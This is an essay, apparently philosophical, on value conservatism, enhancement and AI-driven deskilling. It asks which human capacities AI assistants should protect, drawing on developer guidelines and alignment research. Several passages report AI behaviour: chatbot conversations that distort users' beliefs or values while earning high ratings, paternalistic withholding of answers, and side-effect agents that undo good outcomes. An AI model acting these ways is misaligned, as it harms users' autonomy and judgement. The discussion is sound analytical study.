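Another possibility is that old things are often more valuable than they look. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who wants to produce as much value as possible can count historical significance as part of a thing's value. *David* might then be worth more than a prettier statue carved yesterday, and keeping it would need no special principle. Pugh and colleagues support this with an example in which Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* and wants to destroy it to make something better. That seems much easier to accept than destroying *David*, although both statues exist and are beautiful, so history seems to matter more here than existence does.

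*Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) agrees that Cohen's own examples do not favour the principle over ordinary views of value, but offers a thought experiment that may. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed and is destroyed today. In the other, the same thing comes into existence today and lasts for ever. If we prefer the second history, we seem to mind destruction itself. Quigley accepts that some people have this intuition but doubts that it explains much of our everyday loyalty to things. We would find it strange if someone were willing to replace her friends for a small gain, but not if someone were indifferent between the two histories.

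Nebel also warns that even if the principle is true, status quo bias may lead us to give it too much weight and to use it as an excuse. The principle gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm. For example, the pyramids were worth keeping, but the slavery in ancient Egypt was not. Nebel thinks that ending an injustice usually matters more than preserving something valuable.

### What the view implies about enhancement

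Pugh and colleagues argue that Cohen's view does not support a sweeping objection to enhancement and sometimes favours it. If a person's life is valuable, a drug that gives her thirty more healthy years preserves something of value. They also imagine Charles, who takes a drug to reduce his envy because it is ruining his marriage. Cohen might regret the loss of the envy, but Charles can't keep both the envy and the marriage, and he has good reason to care more about the marriage.

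Pugh and colleagues also distinguish improving a thing from replacing it. Parents can accept a child completely and still help her learn, but exchanging her for a cleverer child would be monstrous. All Souls remained the same college when it installed electricity, but a glass tower in the middle of its main quadrangle would spoil it, even if the tower took a century to build. Pugh and colleagues call a change *organic* if it fits a thing's history and character. They note that average IQ scores have risen for generations and that few people would call this a change for the worse.

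Organic change is admittedly hard to define. Opponents and supporters of enhancement could each classify any new drug to suit their own position. Still, the idea limits the conservative objection mainly to radical changes, especially sudden ones.

*Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* (Davies, 2016) examines a related reason the philosopher Nicholas Agar gives for opposing radical enhancement. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens turn people into emotionless "pod people", who are satisfied with the change. Agar thinks it would be a mistake to become one, even though you would be glad of it afterwards. A huge rise in intelligence might similarly make you lose interest in what you now love. For example, if your partner did not have the enhancement, everything you used to enjoy together might bore you.

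Davies thinks this prediction is too gloomy. A music lover would probably go on loving music, though perhaps not the same music, and a couple of very unequal intelligence could still enjoy food, travel and conversation. Davies accepts that the risk to a relationship is a reason for caution, but other things could outweigh it, and the enhancements most likely to change what people value may also bring the largest benefits. Davies also thinks that Agar's worry does not extend to a drug that stops ageing. Agar predicts that people with centuries ahead of them would avoid even a trip to the cinema for fear of dying on the way, but even if they did, they would still love the same people.

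Agar also fears that there would always be a reason to have the next enhancement. Davies compares this to walking along an endless beach that gets slightly better the farther you go. Most people would eventually sit down, although they could not say why that spot was better than one ten metres farther on. The beach is an awkward case for the reversal test, because someone who sits down rejects both walking on and walking back without believing she has found the best place. She can answer that she came to enjoy the beach and has to stop somewhere, but that reason would have been just as good at many other spots.

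### Partiality to humanity

In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu (2016) try to give opponents of enhancement a stronger argument. Most people think you may save your own mother from a fire before saving a stranger. Perhaps it is also permissible to be partial to humanity, and so to prefer to remain human even if another kind of being would be better.

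It is hard to explain how favouring human beings because they are human differs from favouring one's own race. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that this preference needed no further justification, since we rush to a burning building as soon as we hear that there are human beings inside. Kahane and colleagues reply that a racist could also claim to need no justification, and that we would be much less moved if we heard that the human beings inside were permanently unconscious. We seem to care mainly that those inside are persons, with capacities such as self-consciousness, and a benevolent alien could be a person too.

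Their own argument adapts Thomas Hurka's account of national loyalty, which depends on a shared history and on the good a nation's people have done together. Human beings share the history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons, and together they have produced science and art. We could therefore be justified, at least up to a point, in saving humanity over an objectively more valuable alien civilisation if we had to choose between them.

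This argument allows an opponent to admit that an enhancement would be beneficial and still have a reason to refuse it. But Kahane and colleagues think the reason is fairly weak and applies mainly to changes so radical that they would break our shared history. It hardly applies to the loss of an ordinary skill, because humanity would still be the same species with the same past if, for example, everyone forgot how to bind books.

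### One person's mastery

Anyone who applies Cohen's view to skills has to decide whether the valuable thing is one person's mastery, a craft that people pass on, or skill in general.

In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher is mainly concerned with mastery. A surgeon has spent her life learning to control her hands precisely and understand the body when her hospital buys robots that operate better than she does. Patients may benefit, but she loses work that gave her life much of its meaning. Danaher suggests that the hospital could instead have invested in drugs to steady her hands and improve her concentration. Evaluative conservatives would have reason to favour biomedical enhancement, because it could help people keep pace with machines and continue doing work they value.

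The argument reverses a common assumption about conservatives, but it depends on how well the drugs work. Danaher describes the effects of existing drugs as rather modest and admits that automation may outpace enhancement. If robots saved more patients than even an enhanced surgeon could, the hospital should put those lives ahead of preserving her mastery. The case for preserving mastery is stronger where less depends on the result, as in furniture making.

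Cohen's view also gives a defence to the objector who minded the programmer's decline but would have accepted seven bugs a week if that had always been normal. The objector can say that the programmer spent years building a skill that became part of how she saw herself, and that a programmer who had never got beyond seven would have had no such skill to lose. This is a real reason to object to the decline, though the gain in assisted performance may outweigh it. There is also less personal value to protect if the programmer never cared much about being good at debugging.

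The same reasoning explains why someone might mind deskilling more than never-skilling, since the student who learned with an assistant has no mastery to preserve. This also seriously limits the argument. Experienced programmers eventually retire, and if all the newcomers resemble the student, mastery of unaided programming could disappear even though no individual programmer lost it.

### A craft that ends without anyone losing a skill

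Suppose forty people paint panoramic maps for ski resorts by hand. Older painters taught them how to distort a mountain's shape so that skiers can see every run at once, and they still argue about how far a painter may distort it. Then an AI system learns to make maps that skiers find just as clear and beautiful. The resorts keep paying the painters they know until they retire, but no newcomer learns the craft. The young people who might have learned it become nurses and animators instead, and are just as skilled and happy in those jobs. Forty years later the last painter retires, still as skilled as she ever was.

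No one seems to be worse off. Each painter kept her mastery for as long as she would have had it anyway, so a conservative who cares only about individual mastery has no objection. The world also has no less skill, since the nurses and animators have as much as the map painters would have had. Someone who values skill in general wants people to have plenty of it, but that gives her no reason to prefer painting to nursing. She would also welcome more skill than people have now, so she can answer the reversal test without relying on Cohen's argument.

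If anything valuable has gone, it is the craft itself, a particular thing with its own history, methods and unfinished arguments. On Cohen's version of conservatism, that alone gives us a reason to keep it. On Quigley's, the reason depends on who would miss it. The painters probably would, even after retiring, and so might some skiers, but once they have died there may be nobody attached to it. On Nebel's, the reason depends on whether ending was bad for the craft. The painters were still arguing about how far to bend a mountain, which suggests that the craft ended too early, although someone could say that it had done its job and reached a natural end.

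Preserving *David* mostly means looking after the statue and leaving it alone, whereas a craft survives only if someone new spends years learning it. Films and old maps could preserve a record of the painting, and a good museum might be enough if the craft's value is mainly historical, but not if its value lies in people practising it. No particular young person has a duty to become a map painter, though, and it would be wrong to push one into it to preserve the tradition. The reason to preserve the craft seems to apply instead to the resorts, or to a public fund, which could make the training available to anyone who wants it.

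This need not take many newcomers. If a career lasts forty years, keeping forty painters at work takes one newcomer a year. Keeping five, who could still teach and criticise one another, takes one every eight years. A fairly weak reason might justify that. The conservative also has a good answer if someone asks why forty is the right number of painters. She can say that it isn't, and that she would accept thirty or fifty. She objects only to a fall to zero, because that would end the craft.

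Her reason would not always count against AI. Over those forty years, the people who direct the map-making system might develop a craft, with standards and arguments they pass on to newcomers. That craft would then be an existing thing of value. If someone proposed to replace it with hand painting, a conservative who had grown up with it would have a reason to object.

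## Which capacities an aligned system should protect

The reasons for keeping a craft alive apply mainly to employers and public funds, which can pay newcomers to learn it. The makers of AI assistants have to decide how their assistants should handle everyday requests. When the programmer asks for a working function by five o'clock, her assistant can just write it, or it can explain the code or suggest that she try first. What it usually does will affect what she can do alone a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic have published instructions relevant to such cases.

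### What the developers ask of their models

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions run out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so the programmer could presumably tell the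 model to stop explaining its code.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document for its AI model, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude not to encourage people to rely on it when this wouldn't really benefit them. They accept reliance of a kind that the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to encourage independent thinking and to respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning.

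A model following either document would probably write the programmer's function by five o'clock. Neither document lists skills to preserve. OpenAI's word "strengthening" implies more than preservation, while Anthropic's test depends on what the particular person would approve of. It is less clear what a model would do in harder cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do when its values conflict. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

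### Keeping capacities at their present level

The principle that an assistant should leave people's capacities as it found them does badly in the reversal test, because it treats a learner's improvement, like a decline, as a departure from the right level. Cohen's conservatism gives some reason to resist changes in both directions, but hardly a reason to stop someone from learning.

A more sensible version would allow increases and prevent only declines. It would protect the programmer but do nothing for the student, who has no such skill to lose. It would also take too much time. A person with forty skills that each need an hour of practice a week would have to practice forty hours a week to maintain them all.

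Anyone who wants to prevent declines must also say what counts as a decline. AI safety researchers had a similar problem when they tried to stop AI agents from causing side effects. An agent carrying a box across a room might knock over a vase because nobody told it that the vase mattered. Its designers can penalise it for changing its surroundings, but they need a *baseline*, a state to compare the result with.

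Krakovna and colleagues compared several baselines in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may prevent changes it should leave alone. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent takes the sushi off the belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent leaves the sushi alone but may undo its own good work. In another simulation, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then puts the vase back, and the vase falls off and breaks as it would have without the agent. These baselines match the two meanings of "status quo" in Bostrom and Ord's story of the poisoned water.

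Whether a change in human skill counts as a gain or a loss can depend on the baseline. Suppose a learner scores 50 on a test of unaided ability. Over a twenty-week course she would reach 70 without AI, but with an assistant she reaches 60. She has gained 10 points compared with where she started and lost 10 compared with learning without AI. Her score is also 5 points higher than if she had used a rival chatbot that did all her exercises, which would have left her at 55, and 20 points lower than if she had used a good AI tutor, which would have brought her to 80.

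| Baseline | Score | How ending at 60 compares |
|---|---|---|
| Her starting point | 50 | Gain of 10 |
| Learning without AI | 70 | Loss of 10 |
| Using the rival chatbot | 55 | Gain of 5 |
| Using a good tutor | 80 | Loss of 20 |

A company that tested its users only before and after the course would report a gain, even though its assistant had held them back. Learning without AI is a better baseline for measuring AI's overall effect on the learner. It may not show this company's effect, since without its assistant she might have used the rival's. But every company can excuse itself by saying that its competitors would have done worse. The tutor's 80 is a standard for what the company could have done. Judging the assistant by it means asking the company to raise the learner's ability, not merely to leave her no worse off.

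Krakovna and colleagues preferred to reset the baseline at every step, comparing the agent's next action with doing nothing from that point on. This avoids the problem with the vase, but it can hide gradual damage. The learner would gain one point a week without AI and gains half a point with the assistant, so each weekly comparison shows a loss of half a point. If after ten weeks she has lost the habit of studying and would gain only half a point a week alone, the comparison shows no loss from then on. The weekly losses add up to 5 points over the course, but she ends it 10 points below where she would have been without AI.

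### Capacities needed to oversee AI

A developer could instead protect only the capacities people need to oversee AI. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI already wants its models to support correction and shutdown and to make their actions easy to follow. Askell and colleagues rank not undermining appropriate human oversight above Claude's other priorities. But a model can accept every correction and still do harm if the person overseeing it no longer notices what needs correcting. People in Shaw and Nave's experiment could reject the chatbot's wrong answers but followed most of them.

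Almost everyone would like people to be better at catching an AI's mistakes, and nobody would want them to be worse. The principle therefore passes the reversal test, but it is not a reason to keep people's ability at today's level, which may soon be too low. Suppose an AI does 1,000 tasks a day and makes mistakes in 2% of them, and people catch 60% of the mistakes. Eight mistakes a day get through. A better AI then does 10,000 tasks a day and makes mistakes in only 1%. If people still catch 60%, 40 mistakes a day get through, five times as many as before. People would have to catch 92% to bring the number back to eight.

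People can have other AI systems do some of the checking, but they would still have to judge whether to trust those systems and decide what counts as a mistake. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) considers the extreme case of AI that performs every task flawlessly once somebody has specified the goal. Yao argues that people would still need to be able to set goals, ask for reasons, challenge decisions, refuse to use the system and rebuild the old practice, and take part in the activities through which they learn to judge. For example, a public agency might send an applicant a clear and correct decision but leave her unable to reach anyone who can explain why the rule exists.

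Yao calls the erosion of these capacities *capacity dissolution* and distinguishes it from ordinary deskilling. A doctor who no longer calculates risk scores by hand may have lost nothing important if she can still tell when a score makes no sense for the patient. But a hospital might keep several experts who can do the calculation while its other doctors approve whatever the system recommends. Yao therefore thinks that teachers, doctors and officials, not just a few experts, need enough independent judgement to avoid approving recommendations automatically, and that the people affected by a decision need a practical way to challenge it.

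This goes further than Appiah's idea of reserve skills. A few sailors who can navigate by the stars are enough for a whole fleet, but every benefits claimant needs to be able to complain for herself, because she knows things about her own case that nobody else does.

The principle would protect the programmer's debugging skill if her company relied on her to check an AI's code, but not if she programmed only as a hobby. That seems right as far as oversight goes. But people could be excellent at supervising machines and unable to decide what to do with their own lives, and the principle gives no reason to object to that.

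### Self-government and moral judgement

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from a difference that many people feel. Using a robot vacuum cleaner seems unobjectionable, but something seems wrong with relying on a language model to choose whom to date or to write one's first academic essay. The paper explains the difference by arguing that the second kind of reliance threatens autonomy. It says people should keep their general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime, the skills a community needs for democratic decisions, and capacities that AI can't simulate, such as moral cognition.

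The claim that AI can't simulate moral cognition is a weak reason to protect that capacity, because it would no longer apply if a later system gave better moral advice than most people could work out for themselves. Autonomy is a better reason because it doesn't depend on what AI can't do. For example, a woman who lets an AI choose her husband hasn't made that choice herself, even if the match is good.

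The paper offers four arguments for its view. One appeals to autonomy and another to unhealthy dependence. A third uses the case of an electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electronic equipment over a wide area. A pulse would make it useful to think without a chatbot, but it would also make it useful to grow food and repair a pump, and neither is an obvious part of self-government. The remaining argument appeals to the right to an open future, the philosopher Joel Feinberg's phrase for the idea that adults shouldn't close off choices a child may want to make as an adult. This reasoning fits never-skilling well, since a pupil who never learns to construct an argument will have fewer options later. It gives much less reason to stop a sixty-year-old from letting the same skill fade.

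The worry about moral judgement is older than today's chatbots. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that people become good at moral judgement much as they become good at a craft, through repeated practice in suitable conditions. Someone who looks after an ageing parent learns when to insist and when to give way. If a robot takes over the care, she may never learn this, and may then be less patient with other people too. Vallor raised similar concerns about automated weapons and digital media, but also thought that technology might improve moral skills.

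One doubt about the argument is that life offers many other opportunities for moral practice. A person who stops navigating may have no other occasion to read a map, but a daughter whose father has a care robot still has to deal with her colleagues, her children and her father. Practice can also make people worse. Some carers become more patient, while others become exhausted and harsh, and a robot that did the lifting at night might leave a daughter more able to be kind. The experiments on AI and skill have tested skills such as algebra and debugging, so they provide little evidence either way.

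Vallor's concern easily passes the reversal test if the parameter is moral skill, because few people think human beings are already wise and kind enough. It is harder to defend if the parameter is the amount of care work. Someone who opposes care robots because families need practice in caring should say whether it would also be good to abolish washing machines and professional nurses, which would give families more practice. If she thinks it wouldn't, she has to explain why the present amount is right. She might reasonably answer that families need some contact with a parent's needs but learn nothing from further drudgery. That answer would still permit a robot that did the laundry and the lifting.

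An assistant that followed this principle would try to improve people's judgement as well as preserve it. For example, before a man sent an angry message to his sister, it could ask him how she was likely to read it. But the same assistant could also gradually replace his values with its own, as Buijsman and colleagues' work on authenticity suggests.

### The ability to recover a lost skill

Perhaps AI may let skills fade as long as people can regain them reasonably quickly. Krakovna and colleagues' penalty for side effects similarly depends on how easily the agent could still reach various states, compared with the baseline. A state that takes *N* steps to reach has a reachability of *γ*^*N*, where *γ* is slightly below 1. Suppose a doctor has become rusty from using AI, each step is a week and *γ* is 0.99. If she needs two weeks to regain her old level of skill, the reachability of that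 level is 0.99², or about 0.98. If she needs five years (260 weeks), it is about 0.07. Had she never used AI, she would still be at that level, and its reachability would be 1. The penalty for this state is therefore about 0.02 in the first case and 0.93 in the second.

Their measure averages over states whether or not they are worth returning to, so it would penalise a vaccine for making an epidemic harder to bring back. A principle about human skills needs a further judgement about which skills are worth being able to recover, since nobody needs to recover the skill of picking pockets.

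The reversal test gives no reason to suspect that the principle reflects status quo bias. If recovery in two weeks is better than recovery in five years, recovery in one week would be better still. The practice required may take more effort than the extra speed is worth, but weighing effort against benefit isn't status quo bias.

A person who wants to recover a capacity also needs an alternative to automation. Yao pairs the ability to refuse automation with the ability to revise a practice, because refusing is pointless if there is no other option. People don't have a real choice if opting out means delays or worse service.

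The student who never learned to program alone has no earlier skill to recover, so what matters is whether she could still learn it. That depends on teachers, exercises and time. If the last people who can teach a skill will retire in fifteen years, society has about fifteen years in which it can easily change its mind. After that, newcomers would have to reconstruct the skill from books and recordings. For people like her, the principle may call for creating an ability to learn that they don't yet have.

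A developer would have trouble following this principle today, because nobody has properly measured how long people take to recover skills after relying on AI. The principle also works badly for values because, as Buijsman and colleagues warn, people may not notice that theirs have changed.

### What a person would endorse on reflection

Anthropic's test of reliance suggests the principle that an AI system may change a person in any way she would approve of after thinking it over with the relevant facts. This principle doesn't require a list of important capacities. A programmer, for example, might be glad to let her debugging skills fade but want to get better at design. Since she could approve of either a gain or a loss in a capacity, the principle doesn't favour its present level.

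A person's reflection may favour the status quo. Suppose one programmer can fix ten bugs a week alone and another can fix seven, and each, after careful thought, approves of exactly the level she has. An assistant could give them a reversal test by asking each how she would feel about having the other's level. If both still prefer their own and neither can say why, we learn little from their approval except where they started.

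AI can also change the preferences by which people later judge it. Before she starts using the assistant, the programmer says she would hate to lose her debugging skill. A year later she has lost much of it and says she doesn't miss it. She may have discovered that she finds design more interesting, in which case her later opinion deserves more trust. Or she may only have grown impatient with working alone, in which case the assistant helped produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Training a system to earn approval a year later would reward it both for satisfying people's preferences and for making those preferences easier to satisfy.

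Her earlier opinion isn't always decisive either. Many people are glad they moved abroad or had children, although they once felt sure they wouldn't be. Changes that a person approves of both before and after are the least troubling. If she disapproves beforehand but approves afterwards, a few weeks without AI might help explain why. If she still doesn't miss debugging once working alone feels normal again, impatience is probably not the reason she approves.

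Evidence from real conversations suggests that people's later approval can be seriously misleading. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, looking for ones that risked giving a person false beliefs about reality, leading her to value judgements that weren't really hers, or getting her to act against her own values. They rated the risk as severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild risks were much more common, at roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. These rates are low, but a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 daily with a severe risk to beliefs at the same rate.

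These figures measure risk, not harm, but Sharma and colleagues also found people who had acted on what the AI told them. Some had adopted distorted beliefs that the AI confirmed, then ended relationships, moved home or confronted people they took for conspirators. Most of them kept their beliefs and expressed no regret, so they would probably have said they endorsed the AI's influence if asked. Others had sent personal messages that the AI wrote for them and later felt that the words weren't theirs, including one who said, "I should have listened to my own intuition."

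Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of harm to someone's value judgements. But their method could detect such harm only if the person recognised it and said so, and they compare the harm to losing oneself in a relationship and realising it years later. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so a developer that trained its model on such ratings could make the problem worse without meaning to.

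The study shows why approval on reflection has to mean more than a good rating or the absence of a complaint. It does not concern skills directly, though, and asking for a piece of code would not normally count as disempowering in this sense.

### Protecting a skill against someone's wishes

If the programmer has thought it over and still wants the assistant to do all her debugging, withholding the answer for her own good is paternalistic. Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid this and to respect a person's decision to do something legal but very dangerous, though it may express concern. Forgetting how to debug is a much smaller risk. OpenAI similarly warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may help a person reflect, but it shouldn't treat a prediction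 of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has made.

Withholding answers may not work, since the user can open another chatbot. It would also be least effective with the people it is meant to help, because they are the most eager for a shortcut.

But a rule that makes people practise a skill isn't always paternalistic. A hospital that has its doctors read some scans without AI is protecting patients, who would suffer if the system failed. The same rule for a hobby photographer would protect only the photographer. This is a reason to treat skills needed for oversight differently from skills that matter mainly to the person who has them. Children are another exception. Schools already make children practise things they would rather not, partly because children can't yet judge what they will want as adults.

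A person's own wishes can also conflict. On Monday the programmer tells her assistant to give her only hints, because she wants to stay in practice. On Thursday, an hour before a deadline, she asks for the answer. Refusing would treat Monday's request as a promise she couldn't take back, but an assistant that had forgotten the request couldn't help her stay in practice. The assistant could give her the answer, mention what she said on Monday and offer to go through the bug the next day. OpenAI's revised guidance allows this, because, as Newsroom America reports, the company wants models to use memories and past conversations to help them understand what people prefer.

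Most people never express a wish either way, so the developer has to choose a default. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, because its way of answering is more like a policy than a single choice. They apply this to requests that a few people might misuse, but it can also help in choosing a default. If the assistant adds a line offering to explain its code, and each person takes two seconds to read it, 1,000 people spend about 33 minutes in total. If it makes each person try the task for fifteen minutes before it helps, they spend 250 hours. The offer would be worth making even if only a few people accepted it, but the compulsory attempt would have to help a large share of them to justify the time.

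### Sensible choices that add up to a loss

Even if every person chooses freely and wisely, people may together lose something they all need. For example, suppose training a junior programmer costs a firm 10 more than giving her work to AI, and eventually produces an expert worth 30 to whichever firm employs her. If only one junior in four stays, the firm can expect a return of 7.5 on its 10, so it does better not to train anyone. But the industry loses a net 20 for each junior the firm doesn't train. Juniors could accept lower pay in exchange for training, as apprentices often have, but some couldn't afford to.

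Nobody in this example has lost a skill, and each person might endorse her own decision on reflection. An assistant that asked each of them would find nothing wrong, but twenty years later there may be too few experts to check the AI's work.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a much broader argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more and more of what people do, these institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, and threatening to strike will no longer give workers leverage. This can happen even if every AI system obeys its users, because each firm replaces its staff to avoid losing business to competitors that already have. The effects can also spread from the economy to politics, as when companies that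 no longer need many workers use their wealth to shape the laws that might have restrained them.

This describes how people could lose influence, but doesn't show that they will. Pensioners have a good deal of political power in many countries although few employers need their work, so votes and savings can evidently protect people to some extent. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and want the system to last, and a society that needed hardly anyone's work would be a new case.

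If the parameter is people's influence over their institutions, someone who shares Kulveit and colleagues' concern has no reason to want to keep it at its present level. Many people have very little influence now, and AI could give them more, for example by helping a tenant understand her lease or a small town challenge a planning decision. Here too, a principle that was meant to prevent a loss also gives a reason to increase what it protects.

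An individual user can do little about losses of this kind. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could do much more, since changing one default might affect how many of them keep practicing a skill. But the company would then be deciding which skills a whole society keeps, and the people affected would lose some influence in another way.
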